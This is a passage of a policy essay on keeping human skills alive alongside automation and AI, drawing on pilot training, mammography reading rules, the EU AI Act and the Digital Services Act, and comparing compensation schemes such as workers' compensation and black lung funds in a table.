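In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warned airlines that constant use of automatic systems could weaken pilots' ability to recover quickly from a dangerous situation, and encouraged them to let pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable. A rule it issued later that year required airlines to train pilots in simulators to recover from stalls and to fly arrivals and departures manually. But in 2016 the Transportation Department's inspector general reported that the FAA had no adequate way of knowing whether pilots were getting enough practice.

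Regulators also need to know which skills fade. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with some of the automation turned off. Their hand-flying was rusty but mostly intact. The pilots had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and noticing that an instrument had failed. A rule that required only more hand-flying would not have addressed those problems.

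Medicine already has rules that regulators could adapt. Doctors who read mammograms in the United States must interpret at least 960 examinations every two years, but the rule does not distinguish between those read with and without AI. Regulators could require doctors to read, say, 100 of the 960 unaided. The AI could still help every patient if its marks appeared after the radiologist had recorded her own opinion. In Britain, doctors in the breast screening program regularly read sets of difficult test cases with known answers. Their scores could reveal declining skill years before anyone lost a job because of it.

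Under the EU's AI Act, people who oversee high-risk AI systems must be able to understand a system's limits and remain aware that they may rely on it too much. The Act does not require anyone to test how well these people perform without the system.

A duty to preserve skills makes sense only where people need the skill to take over when AI fails or to notice when it is wrong. A pilot must be able to take over from an autopilot within seconds, but it would be hard to justify making delivery drivers practice with paper maps. Practice also takes time away from other work, so if an AI system becomes far more reliable than any doctor, having doctors practice reading medical images without it may cause more deaths than it prevents.

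Supervised exams without AI already measure students' unaided ability, although a falling average does not show that AI is responsible. Measuring public knowledge is harder. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to assess each year the risks they pose to public debate and elections, and to give approved researchers access to data. A similar rule could require chatbot developers to publish how often their chatbots' answers about local government are wrong, but this would not measure what residents believed.

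Money could do more for the town that lost its newspaper than for the radiologist. Paying a reporter $80,000 a year to cover the council would cost about $4.44 for each of the town's 18,000 residents. Nobody would have to prove who had been misinformed or by which chatbot. If the council controlled the money, the town would still have to protect the reporter from its pressure.

### What each payer gains by reducing harm

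| Instrument | Who pays | What the recipient must show | Whether the payer gains by reducing harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' compensation with a disease list | Employer or its insurer | A listed disease and listed work | Yes, if premiums follow claims, but late for slow diseases |
| Black lung benefits from an operator | Usually the most recent mine employer | Disabling black lung from mining | Yes, but decades later and only if it survives |
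| Black lung trust fund | Coal producers, and taxpayers through loans | The same | No, the tax depends on tons sold |
| Unemployment insurance | Employers | Past earnings and a lost job | Yes for layoffs, up to the maximum rate; no for jobs never offered |
| Trade Adjustment Assistance | Taxpayers | A job lost partly to imports | No |
| Levy on AI revenue or use | AI companies | Depends on the program | Hardly, except by selling less |
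| Wage insurance | Whoever funds it | A lost job and lower pay in a new one | No, unless the premium follows layoffs |
| Duty to preserve skills | Employer or developer | Nothing | Yes, if regulators test the skill itself |

The compensation schemes that require the least proof from victims mostly give the payer little reason to prevent harm. Unemployment insurance is a partial exception because the state can see which employer laid off the worker. When a slow harm has many causes, nobody can adjust a company's bill to its own record without first working out its share of the harm, which victims do not have to prove when a pooled fund pays them.

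Governments can combine a fund with direct regulation, as Congress did for coal. A mine that halves its dust still pays the same tax per ton into the fund, but the 1969 law limited the amount of dust in the air. Among miners with at least 25 years of work, the share with black lung fell from about a third in the early 1970s to about one in twenty by the late 1990s. The dust limits probably caused much of this decline. Severe cases have since increased, which GAO links to miners cutting through rock to reach thinner coal seams. Rock dust often contains silica, which is more harmful than coal dust, and the old limits did not control it well enough.
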